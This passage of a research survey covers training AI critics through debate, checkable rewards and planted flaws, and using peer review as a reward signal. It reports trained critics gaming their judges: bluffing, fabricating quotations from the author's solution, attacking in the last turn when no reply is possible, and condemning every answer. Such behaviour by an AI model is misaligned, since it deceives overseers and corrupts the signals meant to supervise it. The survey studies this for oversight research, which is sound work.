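Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also found that the critic wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the answer for a catastrophic, "irrefutable" flaw. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did.

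Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. In another, they told it to make the strongest possible case against the author. After training, they saw the same adversarial quibbling with both prompts.

All of these results come from critics whose visible critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the author's accuracy collapsed. A dishonest critic is therefore a problem even for a developer who only wants a good author. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

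An inability to recognise correct answers probably doesn't explain the critic's dishonesty. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the author fixed and used the right answers to reward the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments changed those votes too rarely.

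The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the author's solution and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. Most of its valid objections were about copying mistakes.

In another test with this weak judge, the researchers told both the author and the critic to mislead it. The author learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

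### Critics that attack every answer

In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, another group of researchers used an easier set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B was both author and critic. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the Qwen model. In the short version of the game, the judge decided after one critique. In the longer version, the author could reply to the critique, and the critic then responded before the judge decided.

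With the Llama judge, both versions made the author more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts alone, though less accurate than training on the right answers. With the Qwen judge, which judged almost perfectly at the start, the methods' results were hard to distinguish. These results come from one run of each version.

In the longer version, the critic learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotional language, complaining, for example, that it fell short of a complete proof. The critic also learned to call the answer correct in its first critique and attack it in the last turn, when the author could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the Llama judge rejected many more correct answers and its verdicts became much less accurate. The same happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

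The author continued to improve because its reward depends on how its answers compare with each other. A judge can therefore be good enough to train the author long after it has stopped being useful for training the critic. Suppose a harsh critic has led the judge to accept only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If four out of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.125. A correct answer earns 0.075 more than that on average and a wrong one 0.075 less, so training still favours correct answers. But the judge also rejects 80% of correct answers, and each of those rejections rewards the critic for a spurious critique.

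Kenton and colleagues partly attribute the difference between the two experiments to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they think this led the other group to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The length of critiques may also matter, since the Qwen critics had several hundred words per turn and the Gemini critics had at most 150.

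### Adding a critic without training it

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, studied whether the critic needs training at all. It used best-of-n sampling, generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, which imitates some of the effect of training without changing the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then select more strongly among the author's outputs, the critic's outputs or both.

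The experiment used 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critique generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

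For example, suppose the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8 when it sees no critique. Ordinary critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.7, which puts the correct solution ahead. The most damaging critiques lower them further, to 0.1 and 0.5, but the order stays the same. The group's follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over several of them. Picking the harshest added little, except on the programming problems when the author could reply.

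This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. The difference in methods may explain why. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n sampling, which selects separately for each question, so the author can't learn a trick that works on all of them. The DeepMind experiment trained the author, which makes such learning possible, and Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks for convincing the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic could therefore be enough against best-of-n sampling but too weak against training. Arcadia Alignment also says its results can't settle whether strengthening the critic helps, because the estimates become noisy when a few critiques dominate.

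The effect varied between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, a more strongly selected critic did help, because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. One problem was to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the simplest case, the walker starts at a centre with two neighbours, and the program's formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also got 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic got 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero.

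Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5. The walker needs one step to reach a neighbour, one step to return and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The critique was right that the program fails on this input but wrong about what it should have returned. A reward based on the judge's verdict would give this critique full credit.

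### When a weak judge can use a critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after reading a debate than after reading only the author's defence of its answer. The study didn't train any models, and the critic was free to agree with the author. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

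| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, author only | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

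The larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to s, and it rejected only requests with s below n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and changed its verdict. In the failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote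 out a table of checks, included a special case for n = 0 that the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection. If this judge's verdict had set the training reward, the critic would have received a low reward for a correct objection.

When debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The critics, too, approved wrong answers more often than they invented flaws in correct ones. These critics had not been trained to win, so critics seem to learn to invent flaws largely from being rewarded for winning.

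Elasky and colleagues stopped using mathematics problems with a single final answer because the models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. The judge had to rule on the answer alone, so a critic that exposed bad reasoning behind a correct answer would lose. The DeepMind experiment used the same rule, and Kenton and colleagues list it as a limitation. This limitation is serious for training critics of arguments, because much of their purpose is to show when a true conclusion has been supported with a bad argument.

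### Changing the rules

The group that trained the Qwen critics suggested two fixes but had not yet tested them. One is to penalize the critic heavily when the author can show that a critique is spurious. As the earlier calculation showed, a penalty works only while the judge accepts real flaws more often than invented ones, and the Qwen critics were steadily reducing that difference. The author is also rewarded for winning, so it would learn to call every critique spurious, and the judge would have to decide which of the two to believe.

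The same group also suggests having both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the author's reply. But the critic could still agree at first and attack at the end, because the author would write its final statement without seeing the attack. Requiring the critic to raise all its objections in its first turn would deal with late attacks more directly.

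Some experiments have used simultaneous turns, though none tested this repair. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used two rounds of simultaneous turns to train debaters on questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Elasky and colleagues also used simultaneous turns but did not train the debaters.

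When debaters make their statements simultaneously, they can't answer each other's latest arguments. Early work already had trouble getting models to engage with each other. Anthropic (2023) found that its models often failed to respond to their opponents, and tried a version in which each side wrote only an opening statement against an imagined opponent. In an early design, Elasky and colleagues had two models each propose an answer, but they abandoned it because the judge scored each answer separately, which gave neither model a reason to discuss the other's answer.

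Letting the author reply has better support, but the benefit depends on the judge. With DeepMind's weakened judge, a reply raised the author's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply didn't improve accuracy. Replies improved accuracy on Arcadia Alignment's programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, and they made no difference to the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied. A reply seems most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which is usually the case with conceptual questions. However, allowing a reply doesn't make either side honest, and DeepMind's author also resorted to capital letters and accusations when it could reply.

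The length limit is the only repair here that has clearly prevented a collapse in training. It stops the critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but it doesn't separate true objections from false ones. The checkability critique of the honesty proposal is 41 words long and the knowledge critique is 27, so both would fit within DeepMind's strictest limit. It often takes more words to refute a false objection, or to explain a subtle flaw, than to make a false objection. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may prevent the critic from explaining real errors properly.

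A more ambitious option is to replace the game with one that has better theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play the prover-estimator game, in which the critic, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the author's subclaims. The questions were about long passages, and stronger models checked the final subclaims. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find. But their players had only a billion parameters each, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how capable models would play.

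### Where no answer can settle the debate

Every task in these experiments had an answer that the researchers could check, and they relied on it even when they kept it out of training. Kenton and colleagues knew that unlimited critiques were harming the author because its accuracy collapsed. On philosophical arguments, they would have seen only that the critic was winning more often, which could also mean that it was finding more real flaws, so they would have had no clear way to choose between a limit of 100 words and one of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the right answers when there are none to check against. That would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but Liu and colleagues' policy had learned one that fooled the stronger model too.

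The judge would also lose its best defence against false objections, which is to redo the calculation. In one of DeepMind's examples, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a case in which the first term of a sequence is zero. The judge redid the algebra, found the same two solutions as the author and dismissed the objection. A dispute over the checkability critique would involve no such calculation, so the judge may be closer to DeepMind's weakened judge, against which the critic learned to bluff.

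A verdict on the whole work is a poor basis for rewarding critics of arguments. An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, but almost any philosophical essay or research proposal has some real flaw. If the judge rejects the honesty proposal, the critic gets the same reward whether it raised the checkability critique or the knowledge critique. The reward would have to depend on whether the judge upholds the objection, and none of these experiments trained a critic that way.

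The prospects are better for training authors, since the judge only has to favour good proposals slightly more often than bad ones. In mathematics, the judge did this even while the critic was misleading it. Whether it would do the same for arguments is unknown, because a persuasive critic could do more damage to a bold, sound proposal than to a cautious one with little content.

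## Training on checkable tasks and planted flaws, and whether the skill transfers

In the debate experiments, the researchers knew the right answers but mostly kept them out of training. A developer who mainly wants a good critic can use such answers in training. The developer trains the critic on code, mathematics or texts with known flaws, where something other than a judge's opinion can confirm its objections, and then uses it on arguments. But the critic gets no feedback on the kind of text it is meant for, so this approach depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks it wasn't trained on.

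### Critics that were too timid or too aggressive

Even with an answer key, it is easy to choose a bad reward. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics of solutions to mathematics problems, leaving the author model unchanged. They first tried three versions of the revision test, which differ in how they treat answers that were already right.

| Reward | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Wrong answer stays wrong |
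|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The final-answer and change rewards made critics too timid. The critics mostly encouraged the author to leave its answer alone, so it spoiled fewer right answers but didn't correct many more wrong ones. The two rewards unsurprisingly had the same effect, because for any given first answer, the change reward is the final-answer reward minus a constant, so both rank the possible critiques in the same order.

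The correction reward made critics too aggressive. They got more wrong answers corrected but also more right answers spoiled. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that an answer is right, and that an objection leads the author to correct a wrong answer 30% of the time and to spoil a right one 30% of the time. If the critic approves, the author changes nothing. The expected rewards are:

| | Approve | Object |
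|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Correction reward | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With the correction reward, objecting pays slightly better even though the answer is probably right, because spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2.

None of the three rewards did much to teach the critic to judge whether an answer was right. The critic gets no reward for a correct diagnosis if the author then fails to fix the answer, and no penalty for a false objection if the author ignores it. Xi and colleagues found that each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

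Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original solution is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the author does next. In the second, the reward is:

reward = (revised answer is correct) + 0.2 × (verdict is correct) − penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic

The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

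| Critic | Author's final accuracy | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | |
| Trained to imitate critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Also rewarded for the revision, using Xie and colleagues' method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Most of the gain over the older method comes from rewarding the verdict, since training with only the second stage already produces most of it. Running both stages in order adds about one more point of final accuracy.

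This repair is hard to apply to arguments because almost every essay has some flaw, so a critic could earn nearly full marks by calling them all flawed. A correct verdict can also rest on a false reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often this happens with hardware designs. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of circuit descriptions, one correct and one faulty, seeing one description at a time. Other models then checked the reason behind each correct verdict of "buggy", and a person checked every reason they called false. Overall, 94% of the reasons named the real defect. But the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty designs buggy and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A reward based only on verdicts would have given it the same credit for correct verdicts with false reasons as for those with true ones.

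### Paying for one objection at a time

A more direct method is to check the objection itself. In *RLAC* (2025), a generator writes a text and a critic names one likely flaw in it. An outside validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The validator also rejects objections to something the text doesn't contain, so the critic gets no reward for misquoting it.

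The researchers tested this on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator's source. The table shows the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by a generator with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct facts | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | |
| Score from a learned reward model | 72.3% | |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Checking only what the critic names | 88.9% | 76,800 |

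Using the critic cut the number of checks by more than four fifths without making the biographies less accurate. This could matter a great deal where checks are slow, such as when an expert needs ten minutes to rate a critique. But these figures measure the generator, and the debate experiments showed that a generator can improve even when its critic has learned bad habits.

The validator also determines which flaws the critic is rewarded for finding, and a validator that checks only facts and arithmetic would again favour the sample-size critique of the honesty proposal. *RLAC* works for biographies because they consist largely of facts that somebody can look up.

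### Planting flaws in texts

If no validator can find the flaws in a text, a developer can plant known ones. The best-known critic trained this way is OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted bugs in code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors compared critiques of the code, and CriticGPT learned from a reward model trained on those comparisons.

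CriticGPT also shows that developers can partly choose the balance between missed and invented bugs. The researchers generated many critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique singled out. With a larger bonus, the critic found more real bugs but also invented more. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs, so training on planted bugs also helped with natural ones, at least in code.

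Since then, researchers have planted flaws in scientific papers, though mostly to test models rather than train them. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a model list a paper's main claims and then alter the text so that one no longer held. Graduate-level researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of one model's errors and 97% of another's were valid. Some of the invalid errors only restated a limitation that the paper already had.

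How hard these tests are depends on which errors the researchers keep. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and had to start again because models found the first set too easily. *FLAWS* has a model plant errors and discards any that the same model can then find. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 632 passed the filters. GPT-5 was also the best model at finding errors in the finished set, catching 39.1% when it could mark ten passages per paper. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100, and the best in Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, caught 71.6% across eight subject areas. These figures aren't comparable as measures of skill. The filtering is still useful for training, because a critic learns nothing from a flaw it always finds.

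Planted flaws also let developers grade flaws by importance, which few other rewards do well. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, then planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Its review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and generally caught a smaller share of those farther away. A developer could give larger rewards for finding flaws close to the main claim, much as the LMCA rubric multiplies strength by centrality.

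Omissions are harder to detect. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 errors, and the seven that none of them caught were all deletions. One deletion, for example, removed a paper's statement about whether its authors had reported every measure they took. The checkability flaw is similar, since the honesty proposal contains no false statement about it but leaves out the possibility that a model is truthful only where someone can check. A critic may also detect a flaw without reporting it. The small reviewing model in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, and some of the errors counted as missed appeared in its log but not in its final review.

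### Planted and natural flaws

A critic trained on planted flaws may learn to spot signs of planting that natural flaws lack. Mahmud made the cleanest comparison, using 42 circuit designs that each existed in three versions: a correct one, one with a planted bug, and one with a bug that a model had made while trying to write correct code. The twelve reviewers missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 reviews and the natural bug in 28 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a natural one sits in code that was written to look right. The reviewers still caught about 94% of the natural bugs, so planted bugs were a useful test in this case, though an easier one.

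For research papers the difference looks much larger. The system that caught over 70% of planted contradictions in main claims found the stated error in only 16% of withdrawn papers, or 26% counting similar concerns. Part of the difference must come from the subject, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in papers from AI conferences, for which the system was designed. Teo and colleagues also had people read 50 of their contradictions, and the readers thought 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. A critic could learn to look for such mismatches without following the argument.

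Making planted flaws look natural doesn't solve this problem. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 84% of the model-written errors for real students' work and rated them more plausible than the real ones. But more than two thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or faulty boundaries, while the students' errors were far more varied. Someone who inspects planted flaws one at a time will not notice that the set is too narrow.

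A better approach is to change how the flaws arise. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs a model inserted on purpose were simple and lacked variety. When asked to add a feature instead, the model sometimes broke existing code by accident, and these bugs were harder for all three models tested. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes training a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn working code back into the kind of code people had to repair.

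Both ideas could work for arguments. A developer could ask a model to defend a difficult position as well as it can, and have experts find where the defence fails. Or the developer could take an essay that its author revised after a referee's objection, restore the earlier draft, and use the objection as the answer key. Authors sometimes give in to bad objections, so an expert would have to confirm each one. But confirming a stated flaw should take less time than searching for an unknown one.

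Retracted papers are a source of natural flaws, but the retraction notes are often vague about what went wrong. One paper's note identifies the problem only as a flaw in Lemma 9. Teo and colleagues' system had objected that the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, "whose correctness is not convincingly established". The strict scoring counted this as a miss. A looser rule would count it as a hit, but would also reward critics for calling any difficult step insufficiently justified, an objection that earns almost no credit under the LMCA rubric. Careful annotation solves this problem but produces little data. One such dataset, mentioned by Xi, Rao and colleagues, has 91 errors in 83 papers. Retractions are also an unlikely source of flaws in philosophy, where authors usually answer a good objection instead of withdrawing the work.

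### Real flaws that nobody planted

A text with a planted flaw usually has other flaws that the answer key doesn't list. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. If a developer penalises every comment that isn't in the key, the critic loses reward for finding real flaws, but without a penalty it does best by making as many comments as possible. *FLAWS* uses only papers that had passed peer review, partly to reduce the risk of penalising a model for finding a real flaw, but peer review doesn't remove every flaw.

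*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also measures false alarms. Models reviewed four copies of each paper, three with planted errors and one without. Each altered copy had only four planted errors, to keep the number closer to that of a typical paper. The unaltered copy shows how often a reviewer objects when there are no planted errors. But if the original has a real flaw, a reviewer who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm.

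Matched copies are more informative when the critic is scored only on the objection that the alteration affects. The honesty proposal uses 500 questions "that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting". If a developer deletes those words, a false answer may only show that the model didn't know, so it becomes valid to object that the test can't distinguish dishonesty from ignorance. The same objection to the original is as mistaken as the knowledge critique. Suppose the critic earns 1 for raising it against the altered copy, loses 1 for raising it against the original, and earns nothing for other objections.

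| What the critic does | Altered copy | Original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the ignorance objection only where it is valid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raises it against both | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Raises only the checkability critique, against both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rewards the critic for checking whether a plausible objection is true of the particular text. It neither rewards nor punishes the checkability critique, because that critique applies to both copies. No judge has to decide whether the objection is convincing, although something still has to recognise it when the critic words it differently. A developer could also use the same pairs to estimate how often a judge accepts valid objections and how often it accepts spurious ones. Both rates are needed to set a penalty.

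Including the original texts matters because a critic that sees only altered ones never practises leaving a sound passage alone. Models already tend to reject sound work. Mahmud's reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed only 59 bugs.

The answer key can also be wrong. When Mahmud inspected the supposedly faulty designs, he found that six of the original 120 worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. A critic trained on that key would have lost reward for correctly judging that those designs worked. For arguments, the key depends on someone's judgment that the alteration breaks the argument, so such mistakes may be more common, and nobody could find them by running a program.

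### Transfer from one checkable task to another

Transfer is easiest to demonstrate on new problems of a familiar type. Xi and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of problems held out of training. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and TheoremQA contains harder questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The figures are the author's final accuracy, for models with 7 billion parameters.

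| Critic | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 19.4% |
| Trained to imitate critiques | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Rewarded for the revision, using Xie and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 21.1% |
| Both stages of Critique-RL | 89.7% | 21.4% |

The skill carried over well to the simple problems, which resemble the training problems, but on the harder ones full training improved on imitation alone by less than a point. With a stronger author on TheoremQA, the fully trained critic's verdicts were right about 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the imitating critic, but the author's final accuracy was 30.4% with the first critic and 29.8% with the second. The critic's ability to judge solutions transferred much better than its ability to help correct them. Xi and colleagues also report good results on news summaries, but they trained that critic on summaries with a learned reward model,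 so those results don't show transfer from mathematics.

Transfer is limited partly because a critic can earn its reward without learning to criticise. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns that on self-contained problems, such as mathematics, the critic may learn to write out the complete solution for the author to copy. This can be the best strategy when the reward depends on the revised answer. Such a critic gets better at solving mathematics problems, which is of little use for finding what is wrong with an essay.

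CriticGPT's results suggest that the skill can transfer further, from code to other kinds of text. OpenAI trained it mainly on code, but also ran it on ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, most of which was not code. It found hundreds of errors. This doesn't show how much of that ability came from the critic training and how much the underlying model already had. The result is also limited to errors that people could recognise once the critic pointed them out.

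### Training on the results of research ideas

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing critics on proposals. Its critic reads a machine learning task, a current solution and a proposed change, and predicts whether the change will make the result better, worse or no different. The researchers ran the experiments, so they know the correct answers. They trained the critic first on critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how often predictions were correct on proposals left out of training.

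| Critic | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after imitation | 55.6% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 60.7% |

So a small model can learn to judge research ideas better than a much stronger one, if someone runs about 28,000 experiments. The form of the critique also mattered. The critics in the table had to compare the old and new solutions on a fixed list of criteria for each task before giving a verdict. When Bai and colleagues let the critic reason freely, its accuracy was almost as high after imitation training, at 54.6%, but reinforcement learning then reduced it to 40.3%. Its analyses became shorter and it began to rely on superficial shortcuts. The reward depended only on the prediction, not on whether the reasons for it were sound.

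Some of the reasons the critics imitated were also suspect. For about a quarter of the examples, Gemini had failed to predict the right result in any of 16 attempts, so the researchers told it the result and had it write an analysis that led to it. Imitating these analyses may teach a critic to write a convincing explanation for a conclusion it already has.

Bai and colleagues then used the critics to choose which ideas an AI agent should try. On 20 tasks that the critics had not trained on, the average score was 30.4 without a critic, 32.5 with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and 34.2 with the trained one. The training therefore transferred to new tasks, though about half the total gain came from adding even an untrained critic. The largest improvement was in the language model tasks, where the trained and untrained critics did equally well.

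Each of these proposals had a result that could prove the critic wrong, but the honesty proposal has none. A critic trained by this method might therefore predict the test score correctly and still miss the checkability flaw.

### Does training on mathematics and code help with conceptual critiques?

Developers have already trained many models heavily on mathematics and code, which provides some indirect evidence about how well this training transfers to conceptual work. Much of it teaches models to reason at length before they answer. If the skill were general, extended reasoning should make models better judges of conceptual critiques. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning on LMCA. Extended reasoning lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, but most changes were small compared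 with the margins of error of about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues' best guess was that training on mathematics and coding doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

The 2026 results in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* seem to point the other way, but they compare different things.

| Model | Error with reasoning | Error without | What "without" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.086 | 0.090 | Ordinary written reasoning only |
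| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 0.112 | 0.098 | Ordinary written reasoning only |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 0.0501 | 0.0651 | A bare number |
| Qwen 3.6-27B (2026) | 0.0997 | 0.1082 | A bare number |

In the 2025 test, models without extended reasoning still wrote an analysis before giving their scores. Claude Opus 4's mistaken rating of the critique about Aunt Dahlia, for example, came with several paragraphs of argument. In 2026, reasoning reduced the error by about 23% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for Qwen, compared with giving a rating alone. The results suggest that writing some analysis first helps, and that in 2025 a longer analysis added little. They don't show that reasoning became more useful between 2025 and 2026.

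The same pattern appears on tasks with answer keys. In Mahmud's test of hardware designs, three models that normally opened with a verdict improved by 11 to 16 points when they had to trace the logic and state their reasons first. Asking them to trace the logic after the verdict didn't help. Extended reasoning didn't change Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 97.4%, which left little room to improve. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors with high reasoning effort and 66 with none, while GPT-5.4 caught 56 with high effort and 60 with none. Differences of a few errors mean little in a test of this size. If extended reasoning adds little even on tasks with answer keys, its failure to help on LMCA is weak evidence that conceptual questions are special.

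These comparisons also have a more basic problem as a measure of transfer. Switching off a model's extended reasoning leaves its trained weights in place, so whatever it learned from mathematics and code could improve its short answers as well as its long ones. The comparisons show whether reasoning for longer at the time of rating is useful, but they don't show whether the training helped.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in a report on February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. But according to public anecdotes, the agents were "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to verify and an agent can try many approaches. We would expect this if skills learned from checkable tasks carry over only partly to other tasks. However, those problems also let an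 agent correct its mistakes as it works, so agents might do better on them even if training had improved their judgement equally everywhere.

A similar gap appears within the Conceptual Reasoning Index. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the best models still scored well below the estimated ceiling for rating critiques. Decision theory is about as abstract as most of the arguments in LMCA, but experts agreed on the answers to its questions. Models seem to handle abstract subjects well when there is a definite answer, and less well when they have to decide how much an objection matters.

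Scores on the index have nevertheless risen steadily since late 2024, while developers greatly expanded training on checkable tasks. The rise can't be attributed to transfer, because developers also changed much else, including the models' size, data and human feedback, and any of these could have made models better at reading philosophy. A low score doesn't prove that transfer failed either, since a model may have more conceptual skill than its ordinary ratings show, as the fine-tuned Qwen judge suggests.

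To test whether skill at finding flaws transfers from code to arguments, a researcher would have to train one copy of a model to criticise code and another to write it, then have experts compare the two copies' critiques of arguments. If both improved equally, the cause would be practice with code in general. Only an advantage for the copy trained as a critic would show that the skill had transferred.

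## What the use of AI reviewers on real papers shows

Developers who want to train a critic on research itself could use peer reviews. Most of the objections in them have no answer key, but there are many more of them than in existing critique datasets. ICML, a large machine learning conference, collected about 91,000 reviews in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*), while LMCA contains 1,461 critiques. Peer review also leaves records of what happened to each paper, which could be used to reward a critic for predicting the paper's scores, acceptance or citations, or for raising an objection that the authors later conceded.

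| Record | What it measures | How a critic could earn the reward without finding a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | How good reviewers thought the whole paper was | Guess the score from the topic and the polish of the writing, then attach any objections |
| Acceptance | Whether the paper passed one committee | Recommend rejection every time |
| Rebuttals | Whether the authors concede a point or the reviewer drops it | Ask for things that authors can promise at little cost |
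| Revisions | Whether the authors changed the text | Request small additions, such as another reference |
| Citations | How much later researchers used the paper | Predict which topics will be popular |
| Corrections | Whether somebody found a flaw and the authors admitted it | Call every difficult step doubtful |

Scores, acceptance and citations apply to the whole paper, so they don't show which objections were valid. Rebuttals and revisions are more promising because they concern single objections, but authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to concede an objection whether or not it is valid. In the honesty proposal example, the author would readily concede the sample-size critique but probably resist the checkability critique, which threatens the main claim. A reward for concessions would favour the trivial critique.

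Reviewers have reasons to give in too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) points out that when a reviewer at ICLR, another machine learning conference, changes a score after the rebuttal, no one can tell from the data whether the reviewer corrected an error or gave in. Authors' silence is also hard to interpret. NeurIPS, a third conference, had two committees review the same papers and reported that, for 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. They may have had good answers to the other reviewers and decided not to spend time writing them.

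### How often two committees agree

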